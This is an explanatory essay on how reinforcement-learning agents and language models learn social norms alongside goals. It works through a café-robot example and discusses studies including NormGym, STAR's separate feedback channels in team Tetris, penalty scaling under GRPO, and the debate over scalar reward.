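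In this record, silence has a definition. If an agent is able to zap a neighbour and does so, the event counts as disapproval. If it is able to and doesn't, the event counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier on these events, which estimates the probability p that the group would punish what the agent sees. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = −[average of log p over the zaps + average of log(1 − p) over the approvals]

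A training batch contained up to 32 zaps and 1,024 approvals, which are occasions when an agent held back from zapping. The formula averages the two groups separately, so one zap in a full batch has as much influence as 32 approvals. Separate averaging is one way to use the approvals without letting them outweigh the rarer zaps.

An agent receives a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval and, in the main experiments, a penalty twice as large for zapping when it predicts approval. This pushes all the agents to punish the same behaviour. Agents learn to comply because being zapped reduces their reward, not because the classifier directly penalises them for breaking the norm.

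In one game, 16 agents planted and ate red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the agents all did better if they agreed on one. But half got double rewards for red and half for green, so they disagreed about which. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so the others could see what it had been doing. This partly avoids the problem of norms that refer to the past, but it also means the classifier can only learn norms about behaviour that leaves a visible trace.

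Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with the classifier planted more than half the field in one colour on average and earned more than groups without it. They also earned more over 10 runs of the second game, which is about cleaning up pollution. Agents in groups with the classifier zapped about as much in total as those without it in the berry game, and more in the pollution game, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from a change in how the agents used zapping.

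The classifiers learned what the group punished, but those punishments did not always benefit the group. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. A version of the private-preference problem also arose, because agents could zap a rival just to reach a berry first, and the record counted every zap as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early pattern may have been as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you". In their design, a selfish habit can become the norm if enough agents share it.

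Vinitsky and colleagues tested two other parts of the design in the pollution game, with 10 runs each. Agents that learned only from zaps they had observed themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents that learned from the public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout, earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once everyone has stopped doing something, there are no new examples of it being punished, so the classifier may stop recognizing it as wrong. The researchers avoided this by freezing the classifier partway through training, but a frozen classifier can't adapt if the norms change.

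### Finding a hidden norm

In NormGym, the simulated community with 50 arbitrary norms, a program checks every move against the hidden norm and puts a red cross on any agent that breaks it. The program catches every violation and its feedback doesn't depend on personal taste, so the absence of a cross reliably means that a move was permissible. Li and colleagues give a newcomer 200 steps to learn the norm, then test the newcomer in new situations.

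Li and colleagues first tried a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the return of each action, and trained a separate network for each norm. Without penalties, the simpler of their two versions reached all its goals in the familiar layout, but only 6.7% of its tests were free of violations. They then subtracted 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, compared with the 10 points earned for reaching a goal. With these penalties, the network reached only 10.7% of its goals, and the share of tests it completed without a violation rose only to 8.0%. It waited on 55.4% of its steps, and in 19.3% of the tests it did nothing but wait.

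An extra reward for each step towards the goal got the network moving again, and it reached 39.0% of its goals. It still completed only 8.7% of the tests without a violation, because the extra reward gave it better feedback on effectiveness but did not teach it the norm.

Li and colleagues also tested seven language models, which could state a guess about the norm and revise it. The three strongest did better than the network, but the other four did worse, completing at most 3.3% of the tests without a violation. For a strong model, finding the norm was harder than obeying it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44.0% of the tests without a violation when it had to discover the norm, and 90.7% when told the norm. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88.0%, which shows that the norms were learnable but not how well a typical person would do.

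The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of other groups. It saw others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but changed its mind only when it was penalized itself. Most human participants said that they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations. The models often learned by breaking the norm, even though watching others would have given them evidence without a penalty.

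They also inferred prohibitions that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the true norm. Such a mistake can last, because an agent that avoids a harmless action never learns from its own experience that the action is acceptable.

To see whether training could help, Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In one exercise, the model read what had happened so far and picked the hidden norm from a list. In another, it chose a good action that complied with the norm, and in a third, it judged whether somebody else's move would break the norm. One version of the model trained on a mixture of the last two exercises. The full game, which had 51 tests, required the model to discover a norm and act on it.

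| Training exercise | Accuracy on that exercise, before and after | Full games completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 2 of 51 |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 1 of 51 |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0 of 51 |
| Choose and judge | 39.7% → 70.2% | 7 of 51 |

The untrained model completed none of the full games, so training on inference alone or action alone hardly helped it to do both. The model trained on a mixture did better, and it also slightly outperformed the specialists at choosing actions and judging moves, although it saw half as many examples of each. But the full-game difference is seven successes versus two, from one training run for each norm family. Li and colleagues tested the specialists on their own exercises and in the full game, but not on each other's exercises, so there is no direct measure of whether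 practice in recognising a norm improves the choice of actions or the reverse.

The model trained only to judge moves also started at a disadvantage, because the others had first learned to imitate successful games while it began from the original model. Its score of zero may therefore be weak evidence of how useful judging moves is. None of the training made the models much better at learning from other agents. Even after practice in judging others' moves, they hardly changed their beliefs when they saw another agent punished.

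## Why do the two signals interfere when they share one channel?

A *feedback channel* is a separate input, such as its own pair of buttons, that tells an agent which kind of judgement it is receiving. The café robot has only one pair of buttons, and its customers may press "good" or "bad" about its manners or about its speed. Three of its options are enough to show the trouble this causes:

| Action | Effectiveness | Permissible | Judgement on effectiveness | Judgement on the norm |
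|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push in at the front | 10 | No | Good | Bad |
| B: join the line | 6 | Yes | Good | Good |
| C: wait by the window | 1 | Yes | Bad | Good |

The people in the café want B, the most effective of the permissible actions.

### Praise and reproach without labels

Suppose each action gets one judgement of each kind. B gets two "goods", so the robot chooses correctly while B is available. But if a delivery trolley blocks the end of the line, the robot has to choose between A and C, which each have one "good" and one "bad". The customers would much rather it waited by the window. The robot can't tell which action is useful but offensive and which is harmless but a waste of time, and it doesn't know what to change about either.

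More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because a hundred customers would produce about fifty "goods" and fifty "bads" for each action. The robot's estimates change with how often people happen to comment on each subject. A's average rises above C's if more than half of the presses are about speed, and falls below it if more than half are about manners.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but that the learning system never receives. One of its examples is a dataset in which people judged some answers by one criterion and the rest by another. In the systems it studies, a person picks the better of two options, and the system gives each option a score so that options with higher scores are more likely to win. The paper proves that, with unlimited data on randomly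 chosen pairs, these scores rank the options by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option beats the others.

In the café, let q be the share of comparisons in which people judge effectiveness. In the rest they judge manners, and pick at random between B and C because both are polite. Adding up each action's chances against the other two gives:

A: 2q

B: (3 − q) / 2

C: 3(1 − q) / 2

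A overtakes C when q passes 3/7, or about 43%, and overtakes B when q passes 60%. These thresholds don't depend on the values 10, 6 and 1, so the ranking would stay the same if pushing in became a hundred times more effective, but a few more questions about speed could reverse it. The mix of questions therefore determines how the robot trades speed against manners, though nobody chose that tradeoff.

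Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option to reveal disagreement. With equal amounts of both kinds of feedback, this method would mark A and C as disputed, and a cautious robot would prefer B. The method still wouldn't separate A from C, because both receive the same mix of feedback. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a method for learning several rewards from people's comparisons, and notes that a single learned reward can conflate distinct criteria.

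### How large a penalty has to be

*Blended feedback* merges both kinds of judgement into one signal, as Alkoby and colleagues did for some of their agents. If somebody has already sorted the judgements by kind, a simple way to blend them is to subtract a fixed penalty, λ, from the effectiveness of any action that breaks a norm. Action A then scores 10 − λ and action B scores 6, so the robot joins the line only if λ is greater than 4.

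At lunchtime the line is longer. Pushing in is now worth 20 and joining the line is worth 5, so λ has to be greater than 15. A penalty of 5 was enough in the morning, but now it leaves pushing in with a score of 15, compared with 5 for joining the line.

In general, the penalty has to satisfy this condition in every state s:

λ > E(s, best unacceptable action) − E(s, best permissible action)

Here E is effectiveness. Only the best action of each kind matters, so C doesn't affect the answer. A single penalty for the whole café has to exceed the largest gap in any state the robot might encounter, and the designer may not know the size of that gap until the robot has been working for a while.

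When actions have lasting consequences, E has to be the expected return rather than the immediate benefit. Suppose pushing in once gets the robot a regular's privileges, worth 1 extra point on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9 those privileges are worth about 10 points in total, and with 0.99 they are worth about 100. A designer who makes the robot more far-sighted may therefore have to raise the penalty too. If every step earns between 0 and R points for effectiveness, and a permissible action is always available, a safe choice is:

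λ > R / (1 − γ)

With R at 10, this means a penalty above 100 for a discount factor of 0.9, and above 1,000 for 0.99.

With a fixed penalty λ, the robot will break the norm whenever it gains more than λ by doing so. That may suit a norm that allows exceptions for emergencies, but the penalty should then depend on how urgent the case is, and λ is the same for every violation. When customers supply the penalty, its size depends on how hard or how often they press "bad", and they have no reason to press harder at lunchtime, when pushing in saves the robot more time.

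### What a very large penalty does to learning

A designer who doesn't know the gaps might set the penalty at 1,000 to be safe. This works for an agent that computes exact values, but a learning agent has to estimate values from examples, and the useful difference between B and C is still only 5 points.

Suppose the robot's model is fitted to the scores −990, 6 and 1. If it predicts −990 for A and 3.5 for both B and C, it accounts for 99.998% of the variation in the scores, which is nearly perfect by the usual measure of fit. But because the predictions for B and C are equal, the robot can't use them to choose between joining the line and standing by the window. With a penalty of 16, the difference between B and C makes up about 17% of the variation, so the same mistake is much more noticeable.

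Shared features add another problem, because pushing in and joining the line both move the robot towards the counter. If a simple linear model starts with all its weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.1, one score of −990 for pushing in can lower the weight for "moves towards the counter" by 99. The model then also predicts −99 for joining the line. The robot waits by the window instead, and since it never joins the line, it never receives feedback that joining is fine. The networks in NormGym also spent much of their time waiting once violations carried a penalty, although that penalty was only twice the reward for reaching a goal.

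Some training methods rescale scores, which makes the size of the penalty matter in a different way. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is widely used to train language models. It scores a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Attempts with positive results become more likely. If the three actions form one group, the results are:

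| Penalty | Raw scores of A, B and C | Normalised scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6, 1 | 0.96, 0.07, −1.03 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 1 | 0.38, 0.76, −1.13 |
| 16 | −6, 6, 1 | −1.05, 0.94, 0.11 |
| 1,000 | −990, 6, 1 | −1.15, 0.58, 0.57 |

In the last row, the robot gets almost as much encouragement to wait by the window as to join the line. The effect fades once the robot stops pushing in, because a group with only B and C has a small spread again.

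Researchers who train language and image models have run into the same problem of scale. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when two rewards are added without rescaling, the one that varies more dominates, and the ratio of their standard deviations determines how much the other is down-weighted. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), on image generation, found it extremely hard to tune the relative weights of two rewards with very different scales.

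Both normalise each reward separately before adding them, a remedy from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues report that this method outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In one comparison, a small model trained this way was up to 6.3% more accurate on problems from a mathematics competition.

Normalising the two signals separately puts them on the same scale but doesn't break the tie between A and C. If each action gets a 1 or a 0 for effectiveness and another for permissibility, A gets (1, 0), B gets (1, 1) and C gets (0, 1). Normalising each column and adding the results gives −0.58 for A, 1.15 for B and −0.58 for C. When two rewards add up to the same total for every action in a group, their normalised values are exact opposites and cancel if weighted equally. Liu and colleagues argue that their method keeps useful differences in such a group,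 but with two equally weighted rewards, this is true only of each reward separately and not of their sum.

Near-ties also cause trouble under GRPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposed rewards can shrink the spread of the totals, and dividing by this smaller spread magnifies noise. If the robot tries only A and C, and small errors make their totals 1.00 and 1.01, the normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if the totals had been 0 and 2.

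Weights can also fail because one objective is easier than the other. Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes mainly for the easier reward, whatever weights the designer assigns. In the café, staying out of everybody's way is easier than getting served, so a robot might master good manners long before it learned to fetch coffee.

### When one number is enough

Maximising a single score still gives exactly the behaviour the café wants if the penalty exceeds every gap, the agent can identify violations, and its estimates are accurate enough to separate B from C.

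A better way to combine the two judgements than a huge penalty is to make one reward conditional on another, as Liu and colleagues recommend. In the café, an action's score would be its effectiveness if it was permissible and 0 otherwise, so A would score 0, B would score 6 and C would score 1. The ranking is correct, there is no penalty to tune and the scores stay between 0 and 10. In their experiments, models trained with conditional rewards did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with only a larger weight on that objective.

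Another option is to limit how much the less important reward can add. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with separate scores from 0 to 1 for the correctness of the answer and the progress of the search, with progress given a quarter of the weight. A fully correct answer therefore always scores higher than a completely wrong one. A less correct answer can still beat a more correct one if both are partly correct, since 0.5 with full progress totals 0.75, while 0.6 with no progress stays at 0.6. A yes-or-no norm avoids that problem because it has no partial scores. If the café robot gets 1 for a permissible action plus 0.025 times the action's effectiveness, A scores 0.25, B scores 1.15 and C scores 1.025.

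However, both methods require a person or program to record whether the action broke the norm, separately from how useful it was, before combining the two into the one number the robot receives. The two signals cannot be recovered from that number without further information. *BalCapRL* (2026) includes a general proof that adding rewards before normalising them maps many different combinations to the same training signal and discards the trade-off between them. In the café, a total of 1 could mean "useful but rude" or "polite but useless".

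### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement-learning researchers also disagree more broadly about whether one number can express everything an agent should pursue. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. Their reward is a *scalar*, or single number. They argue that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and that a person can supply it, even for a goal she can recognise but not define. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise. In their view, an agent rewarded among other agents would learn to anticipate and influence them, and might learn to bluff.

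Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose politeness came in degrees, and the robot had three options worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for effectiveness and politeness. With weights that add up to 1, one of the extremes always scores at least 5 and the compromise always scores 4. They also point out that no scalar can represent some forms of *lexicographic* ordering, in which any improvement in the first objective outweighs every improvement in the second, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Against the argument about generality, they reply that a list of rewards is the more general form, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

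Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments. An agent that stores its objectives separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision. If the café decided that robots carrying hot soup may go first, a robot that had stored only a total score of −6 for pushing in could not separate the penalty from the rest of the score. They also worry that an agent trading electricity for households could maximise its reward by unacceptable means, such as bluffing on the market. They concede that an agent with a scalar reward might develop separate internal rewards by itself, but think designing them in is more practical.

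The objection about compromises doesn't apply to the café's yes-or-no norm. All permissible actions get the same score for manners, so if the penalty is large enough, the most effective of them always has the highest total score. The argument about changing priorities is more relevant, because customers revise their rules.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar reward based only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if that goal is a weighted sum. This rules out lexicographic goals, except in trivial cases. But if a designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, some scalar reward will do that, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

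The three-action example shows how both results can be true. A penalty of 1,000 correctly makes always joining the line the best policy, but it can still rank flawed robots differently from a strict lexicographic rule. Suppose one robot always waits by the window and scores 1, while another pushes in once in every thousand orders and otherwise joins the line, averaging about 5. The penalty ranks the second robot higher, whereas the lexicographic rule ranks the first higher because it never breaks the norm. A penalty above about 5,004 would also rank the first robot higher, but a robot that pushed in once in a million orders would then score higher than the one by the window.

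Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank flawed policies correctly too. That is a good reason, but it is less clear that the strict rule ranks them correctly here. Many café owners would prefer a robot that is rude in one order out of a thousand to one that never fetches coffee.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) lists five axioms that preferences must meet for a scalar reward to represent them. One is *independence*: if you prefer X to Y, mixing the same third option into both should not reverse your preference. Goals with a limit can violate it. Suppose the café tolerates pushing in on up to 10% of orders. Robot X pushes in on 20% of orders and joins the line for the rest, while Robot Y always waits by the window. The café prefers Y because X exceeds the limit.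 Now mix in a third option by making both robots join the line on a random half of their orders. X then pushes in on only 10% of orders and averages 6.4, compared with 3.5 for Y, so the café now prefers X.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. A scalar reward can represent several drives, because the state can include whatever changes their relative importance. It may not be able to represent a goal with a limit. The best policy for such a goal may need to be random, such as pushing into the line on exactly 10% of orders, but every scalar reward has a best policy that isn't random. This matters less for a norm that tolerates no violations, since the best policy is to join the line.

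The reward can also depend only on what the state records. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that there are tasks no reward based on the current state can express. It also gives efficient methods for deciding whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructing one. Bowling and colleagues show that adding information to the state can fix some of these failures. In the café, the state would have to include who arrived first.

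Silver and colleagues are right that a suitable scalar reward exists for the café's rule about queues, as long as the state contains enough information. But the formal results are about rewards that somebody has already specified, and a robot among customers has to infer the reward from their feedback.

### Teaching a goal and a norm through one reward model

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues tested this in simulation in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022). Their agent moved around a 5-by-10 grid in which each cell had one of five colours. It had to reach a cell of the goal colour without entering cells of the prohibited colours, which represented rooms it should stay out of. The agent could observe the colours but was not given their meanings.

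The agent had a single *reward model*, a learned function that stood in for the teacher's judgement. The model kept one weight, w, for each colour, and the agent planned as if entering a cell earned it that colour's weight. When the teacher gave feedback f on an action a in state s, the agent adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −f log π(a | s; w)

This resembles the COACH update, except that it changes the value of colours rather than the policy directly.

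The teachers were programs. One kind was forward-looking and considered long-term consequences, judging each action by its advantage under the agent's current policy. Another judged only the latest action, assuming the agent would behave perfectly afterwards, and subtracted an extra penalty if the action broke the norm. Both converted their judgements into a ranking, which for the forward-looking teacher ran from −2 to 2. Some teachers could also tell the agent the correct action. Hsiung and colleagues described six teaching strategies in all, some of which used the raw advantage.

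The results are averages over 50 random seeds, and the agent's discount factor ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Success and violations were separate measures, so a gain in one could not hide a loss in the other. Success was the percentage of the 50 starting cells from which the agent reached the goal, and violations were the average number of norms it broke on the way.

With the forward-looking teacher, agents with a high discount factor reached the goal but committed many violations, while those with a low discount factor committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal. With the teacher that judged only the latest action, violations stayed low at every discount factor, and agents with a high discount factor also learned to reach the goal. Agents with a low discount factor still had less success.

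The discount factor affects both whether the agent obeys the norm and how strongly it pursues the goal, as an invented example shows. Suppose the short route to the goal passes through a prohibited cell on the first step and arrives on the third, while a detour arrives on the seventh. The agent has learned weights of 10 for the goal colour, −2 for the prohibited colour and 0 for the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth −2 + 0.9² × 10, or 6.1, and the detour is worth 0.9⁶ × 10, or 5.3, so the agent takes the short route and breaks the norm. With a discount factor of 0.3, the short route is worth −1.1 and the detour only 0.007, so the agent avoids the prohibited cell but has almost no incentive to head for the goal.

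A weight of −10 for the prohibited colour would make the far-sighted agent take the detour. The forward-looking teacher didn't reliably teach such a weight because it had already weighed the norm against progress towards the goal when giving feedback. Hsiung and colleagues also attribute this to a mismatch in time horizons. The teacher assumed a long-term outlook without knowing the agent's discount factor, while the agent interpreted each feedback number as the immediate consequence of its latest action. The other teacher's feedback was mostly about the latest action, so the agent interpreted it correctly.

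Mixing this second kind of feedback with instructions also worked. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to raise success. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed to be the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

The successful agents are good evidence that an agent can learn both a norm and a goal from one stream of numbers. The comparison doesn't show which change made the difference, because the better teacher ignored the agent's current policy, judged only the latest action and added a penalty for violations. Unlike customers, that teacher also knew the norm and the correct route perfectly.

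The reward model could separate the two signals largely because goal cells and prohibited cells had different colours. It could give one colour a high weight and the other a low one, even though the feedback on both arrived as the same kind of number. If the cells had been the same colour, they would have shared a weight, and no amount of feedback could have taught the agent to enter one and avoid the other.

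In the café, the robot reaches the same counter whether it pushes in or joins the line. A reward model that receives only the robot's position can't distinguish the two when the robot arrives. It would also need information about whether somebody else was waiting first. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, a follow-up to the grid experiment, treats a set of context-specific norms as a reward function, but such a model can still learn norms only about the parts of the context it receives.

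## What happened when agents were taught both by separate channels?

If the café's customers had one pair of buttons for speed and another for manners, the robot wouldn't have to guess what a press was about. Alkoby and colleagues designed a training method on this principle, called STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement). It extends TAMER, which learns effectiveness from a trainer's button presses, by adding a channel for actions that are unacceptable however effective they are.

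STAR was tested in a team version of Tetris. Agents that learned from both channels broke none of their team's norms, while agents that received the two judgements as one merged signal broke them in about a quarter of their actions. This result favours separate channels, but several details of the experiment weaken the evidence.

The project was originally about morality. The Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for Stone to develop a method then named M-TAMER, according to its grant summary *Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback* (2023), posted some years after the work. Human teammates would object when an agent did something morally bad, and the agent would develop an "inner-conscience". The later papers mostly use the term "social norms" instead, but the idea of a separate objection is the same.

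### How STAR chooses an action

Alkoby and colleagues observe that most earlier methods use the same formalism for the goal and for the social boundaries. This makes the calculations easier, but the two are independent and may need different representations. STAR therefore assumes that the teacher has two functions in mind:

Hₑ(s, a) = any real number

Hₛ(s, a) = 0 or 1

Hₑ is how effective action a is in state s. Hₛ is whether the action is permissible, with 1 for yes. The agent learns a model of each function and uses the models as follows:

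1. The *selector* proposes the action with the highest predicted effectiveness.
2. The *social filter* checks whether the agent's other model predicts that this action is permissible.
3. If the filter rejects the action, the selector proposes the next most effective one, and so on until one passes.
4. The agent performs the action that passed, and a supervised learner uses it to refine the models.

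The whole procedure amounts to one formula, in which the hats mark learned estimates:

chosen action = the a with the highest Ĥₑ(s, a) among those with Ĥₛ(s, a) = 1

In the café, pushing in is worth 10, joining the line 6 and waiting by the window 1. The selector proposes pushing in, the filter rejects it, and the robot joins the line. If a delivery trolley blocks the line, the robot waits by the window. At lunchtime, when pushing in is worth 20, the robot still joins the line, whereas a fixed penalty might no longer be large enough to stop it from pushing in.

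Separate channels also prevent ambiguous feedback when an action is effective but breaks a social norm. A customer can press both "effective" and "unacceptable" for the same action, so each model gets an accurate label. If the café later allows robots carrying hot soup to go first, only the social model has to change.

Like TAMER, STAR treats feedback as a judgement of an action's long-term effects, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. In the fourth step, the learner receives the performed action as an example of the most effective permissible action, even though the agent chose it only because its own models ranked it that way. If the teacher doesn't correct a mistake, this step could strengthen it.

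### What the design takes for granted

STAR assumes a sharp boundary between permissible and unacceptable actions. The filter treats a slight inconvenience and a serious one alike if both are classed as unacceptable, so it can't pick the less serious one.

It also needs at least one permissible action in every state. Suppose the robot is standing in the café's doorway. Staying would block customers who want to leave, and moving would push it into the line. The selector would go through the whole list without finding a permissible action.

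The method also assumes that all the teammates share one social code, the rule for which actions the team accepts, so a single person's feedback could teach every agent in the experiment. If one customer lets robots go first and another objects, the social model gets contradictory labels for the same action and has no way to record who gave each one.

Finally, the agent's first offence must not do serious harm, since people usually reproach it only after it has offended. They would be less patient with a robot that learned by spilling hot coffee on somebody than with one that learned by pushing into a line once.

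Alkoby and colleagues also assume that the person has specified the goal precisely. By contrast, they say, most researchers working on *value alignment* (making an agent's aims match people's) look for errors in the goal, inadequate constraints or gaps in the agent's knowledge. In STAR, the agent can have the right goal and still pursue it in a way its teammates won't accept.

### Team Tetris

Alkoby and colleagues presented a three-page version of their paper in 2019 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. That version describes only the design, and the experiment is in a longer version.

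Two agents and a teacher shared one Tetris board. Each agent controlled its own blocks until it had placed them, and the score depended on how many rows the whole team cleared. The blocks were red, green or blue, and each agent liked or disliked having certain colours next to each other. These preferences didn't count towards the score, so the agents could play well and still annoy each other.

An agent's *affinity* for a board is the number of neighbouring pairs it likes minus the number it dislikes, with strong likes and dislikes counted twice. If an agent likes six pairs on a board and strongly dislikes eight, its affinity for that board is 6 − 2 × 8, or −10.

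The researchers defined four social codes:

- The *global* code forbids an action if it lowers the team's total affinity.
- The *simple* code forbids an action if it lowers the affinity of any other agent.
- The *relative* code lets an agent cost a teammate something only if the agent gains more than the teammate loses, or loses more itself.
- The *permissive* code allows everything.

Suppose an agent places a block that creates one new red-blue pair and changes nothing else. The first agent dislikes this pair and the second strongly likes it, so the first agent's affinity falls by 1 and the second's rises by 2. The team gains 1, and the global code allows the placement whichever agent makes it. Under the simple code, the first agent may place the block because it harms only itself, but the second may not because it would harm the first.

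The other pairs work the same way. Neither agent cares about neighbours of the same colour, which leaves three combinations:

| New pair | First agent | Second agent | Global code | Relative code | Simple code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | +1 | −2 | Forbids it to both | Forbids it to the first agent | Forbids it to the first agent |
| Green-blue | +2 | +1 | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
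| Red-blue | −1 | +2 | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it to the second agent |

A placement is equally useful for clearing rows under every code, so the researchers could change the norm without changing the task. The table also shows that an agent can't always follow the norm by copying its partner, because some placements are acceptable from one agent but not from the other.

Each code is based only on the immediate change to the board. Counting the effects over the next few turns as well would have meant working out every possible future board and its probability, and the researchers assumed that people don't do this while giving feedback in real time.

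### Four kinds of feedback

The design gave the teacher the same instructions and the same separate buttons in every condition. The researchers varied only what reached the agents:

- With *parallel* feedback, the agents received both judgements on separate channels and used the full STAR design.
- With *effectiveness feedback alone*, they received only the judgements on effectiveness, as in TAMER. This was the baseline.
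- With *social feedback alone*, they received only the judgements on permissibility and chose at random among the actions they considered permissible.
- With *blended* feedback, both judgements arrived on the effectiveness channel. An agent received praise if the action was effective or permissible, and a reproach if it was ineffective or unacceptable.

Keeping the buttons the same is a good design choice because it prevents a simpler interface in one condition from changing how the teacher behaves. In the reported experiments, however, the teacher was a *human proxy*, a program that gave feedback in a person's place. It followed a fixed policy, which the researchers acknowledge was not the best possible one.

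Every condition used the same ten games, with the blocks in the same order, and a game ended when the board was full. The researchers stopped after ten games because earlier work had shown that agents quickly learn to be effective from this kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Unacceptable actions | Average rows cleared per game |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness alone | More than 30% | 1,118.6 |
| Blended | About 25% | 385.5 |
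| Parallel | None | 281.38 |
| Social alone | No figure given | 0 |

The row counts are averages over the four codes, except for effectiveness alone, where the code doesn't affect play. Agents in that condition ignored the norms and cleared more rows than any others, so their count is a practical upper bound, though a better teacher might have taught them to clear more.

The researchers concluded that parallel feedback is the best way to teach an agent to be both social and effective. Agents trained with blended feedback cleared 37% more rows than those trained with parallel feedback, but committed many offences. A team would therefore prefer the parallel agents if it tolerates no offences, but not if it cares mostly about clearing rows.

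### What the averages leave out

It is surprising that agents that learn from reproaches committed no offences at all, because an agent that has never had social feedback shouldn't know what its team forbids and should offend at least occasionally at the start. The researchers attribute the result to very fast learning, but that would produce few offences rather than none. The agents might have practised before the ten games, or their social model might have begun by rejecting unfamiliar actions. Either would make the result less informative about how many people an agent has to offend before it learns.

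The offence rates also lack a random baseline. An agent that placed its blocks at random would sometimes break the codes, and without knowing how often, it's hard to say whether 25% shows partial learning or none. If the percentages are averages over all four codes, they also understate the problem, because nobody can break the permissive code. An average of 25% over four codes would be about 33% over the three that forbid anything.

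The permissive code raises a more serious question about the row counts. When everything is permissible, a correct filter never rejects an action, so STAR should play just as well as an agent that has only effectiveness feedback. That agent cleared 1,118.6 rows. An average of 281.38 over four codes makes a total of 1,125.52, which leaves this for the other three codes together:

1,125.52 − 1,118.6 = 6.92 rows

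That is about 2.3 rows per game for each code. If this reconstruction is right, the agents behaved perfectly under the codes that imposed real limits, but they hardly played Tetris. If it is wrong, the STAR agents did much worse than the baseline even when there was no norm to obey, and the second channel interfered in some other way with their learning to play effectively. Neither possibility fits well with the claim that agents can learn both to follow the norms and to be effective.

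The codes may have made it hard to clear rows. A completed row disappears, along with the colour pairs in it. Suppose clearing a row removes five green-blue pairs and changes no others, so that the first agent's affinity falls by 10 and the second's by 5. If the codes compare the board before and after the row disappears, the global and simple codes both forbid clearing it, and the relative code allows only the first agent to clear it. Well-behaved agents would face this problem more often, because they would have filled the board with pairs their teammates like.

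As evidence that the parallel agents improved, the researchers plotted the rows cleared in each of the ten games, with one curve for each code. They divided each game's total by the total in the best game, so a team that cleared 1, 2 and 3 rows in successive games would have the same curve as one that cleared 400, 800 and 1,200. The curves rose for the permissive, simple and relative codes, which is some evidence of learning, but they don't show how well the agents played.

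For the global code, the curve showed no clear improvement. The researchers say this is because the code is much more restrictive, since an agent has to consider all its teammates. The definitions don't obviously support this. For a single new pair, the global and simple codes each forbid two of the six combinations of pair and agent. The global code is also more lenient in one respect, because one agent's gain can make up for another's loss. If the first agent creates two red-green pairs and one green-blue pair, it gains 4 and its partner loses 3, which the global code allows and the simple code forbids.

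### What the blended condition tested

The rule for blended feedback is ambiguous about the cases that matter most. If an action is effective but unacceptable, it qualifies for praise because it is effective and for a reproach because it is unacceptable. The result depends on what the agent receives when both apply:

| Action | If praise wins | If the reproach wins | If they cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
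| Pushes in | Good | Bad | Nothing |
| Joins the line | Good | Good | Good |
| Waits by the window | Good | Bad | Nothing |
| Blocks the line | Bad | Bad | Bad |

If praise overrides criticism, the robot is told "good" for everything except blocking the line, so it has no reason to stop pushing in or to prefer joining the line to waiting by the window. Even if using a single channel isn't a problem in general, this could explain why the blended agents broke the norms nearly as often as agents that were never taught them, and cleared only about a third as many rows.

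If reproach overrides praise, the single channel works well in the café. The robot hears "good" only when it joins the line, because no other action is both useful and polite. Yes-or-no feedback couldn't convey degrees of effectiveness, but it would give the robot no incentive to offend. If praise and reproach cancel out, joining the line is still the best choice, but when the line is blocked, the robot can't tell whether pushing in or waiting is better.

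The permissive code could help identify which rule the agents faced. Nothing is unacceptable under it, so if reproach overrode praise, the blended agents should have matched those with effectiveness feedback alone. If praise overrode reproach, they would have received "good" for every placement and learned nothing. The average over the four codes hides this difference.

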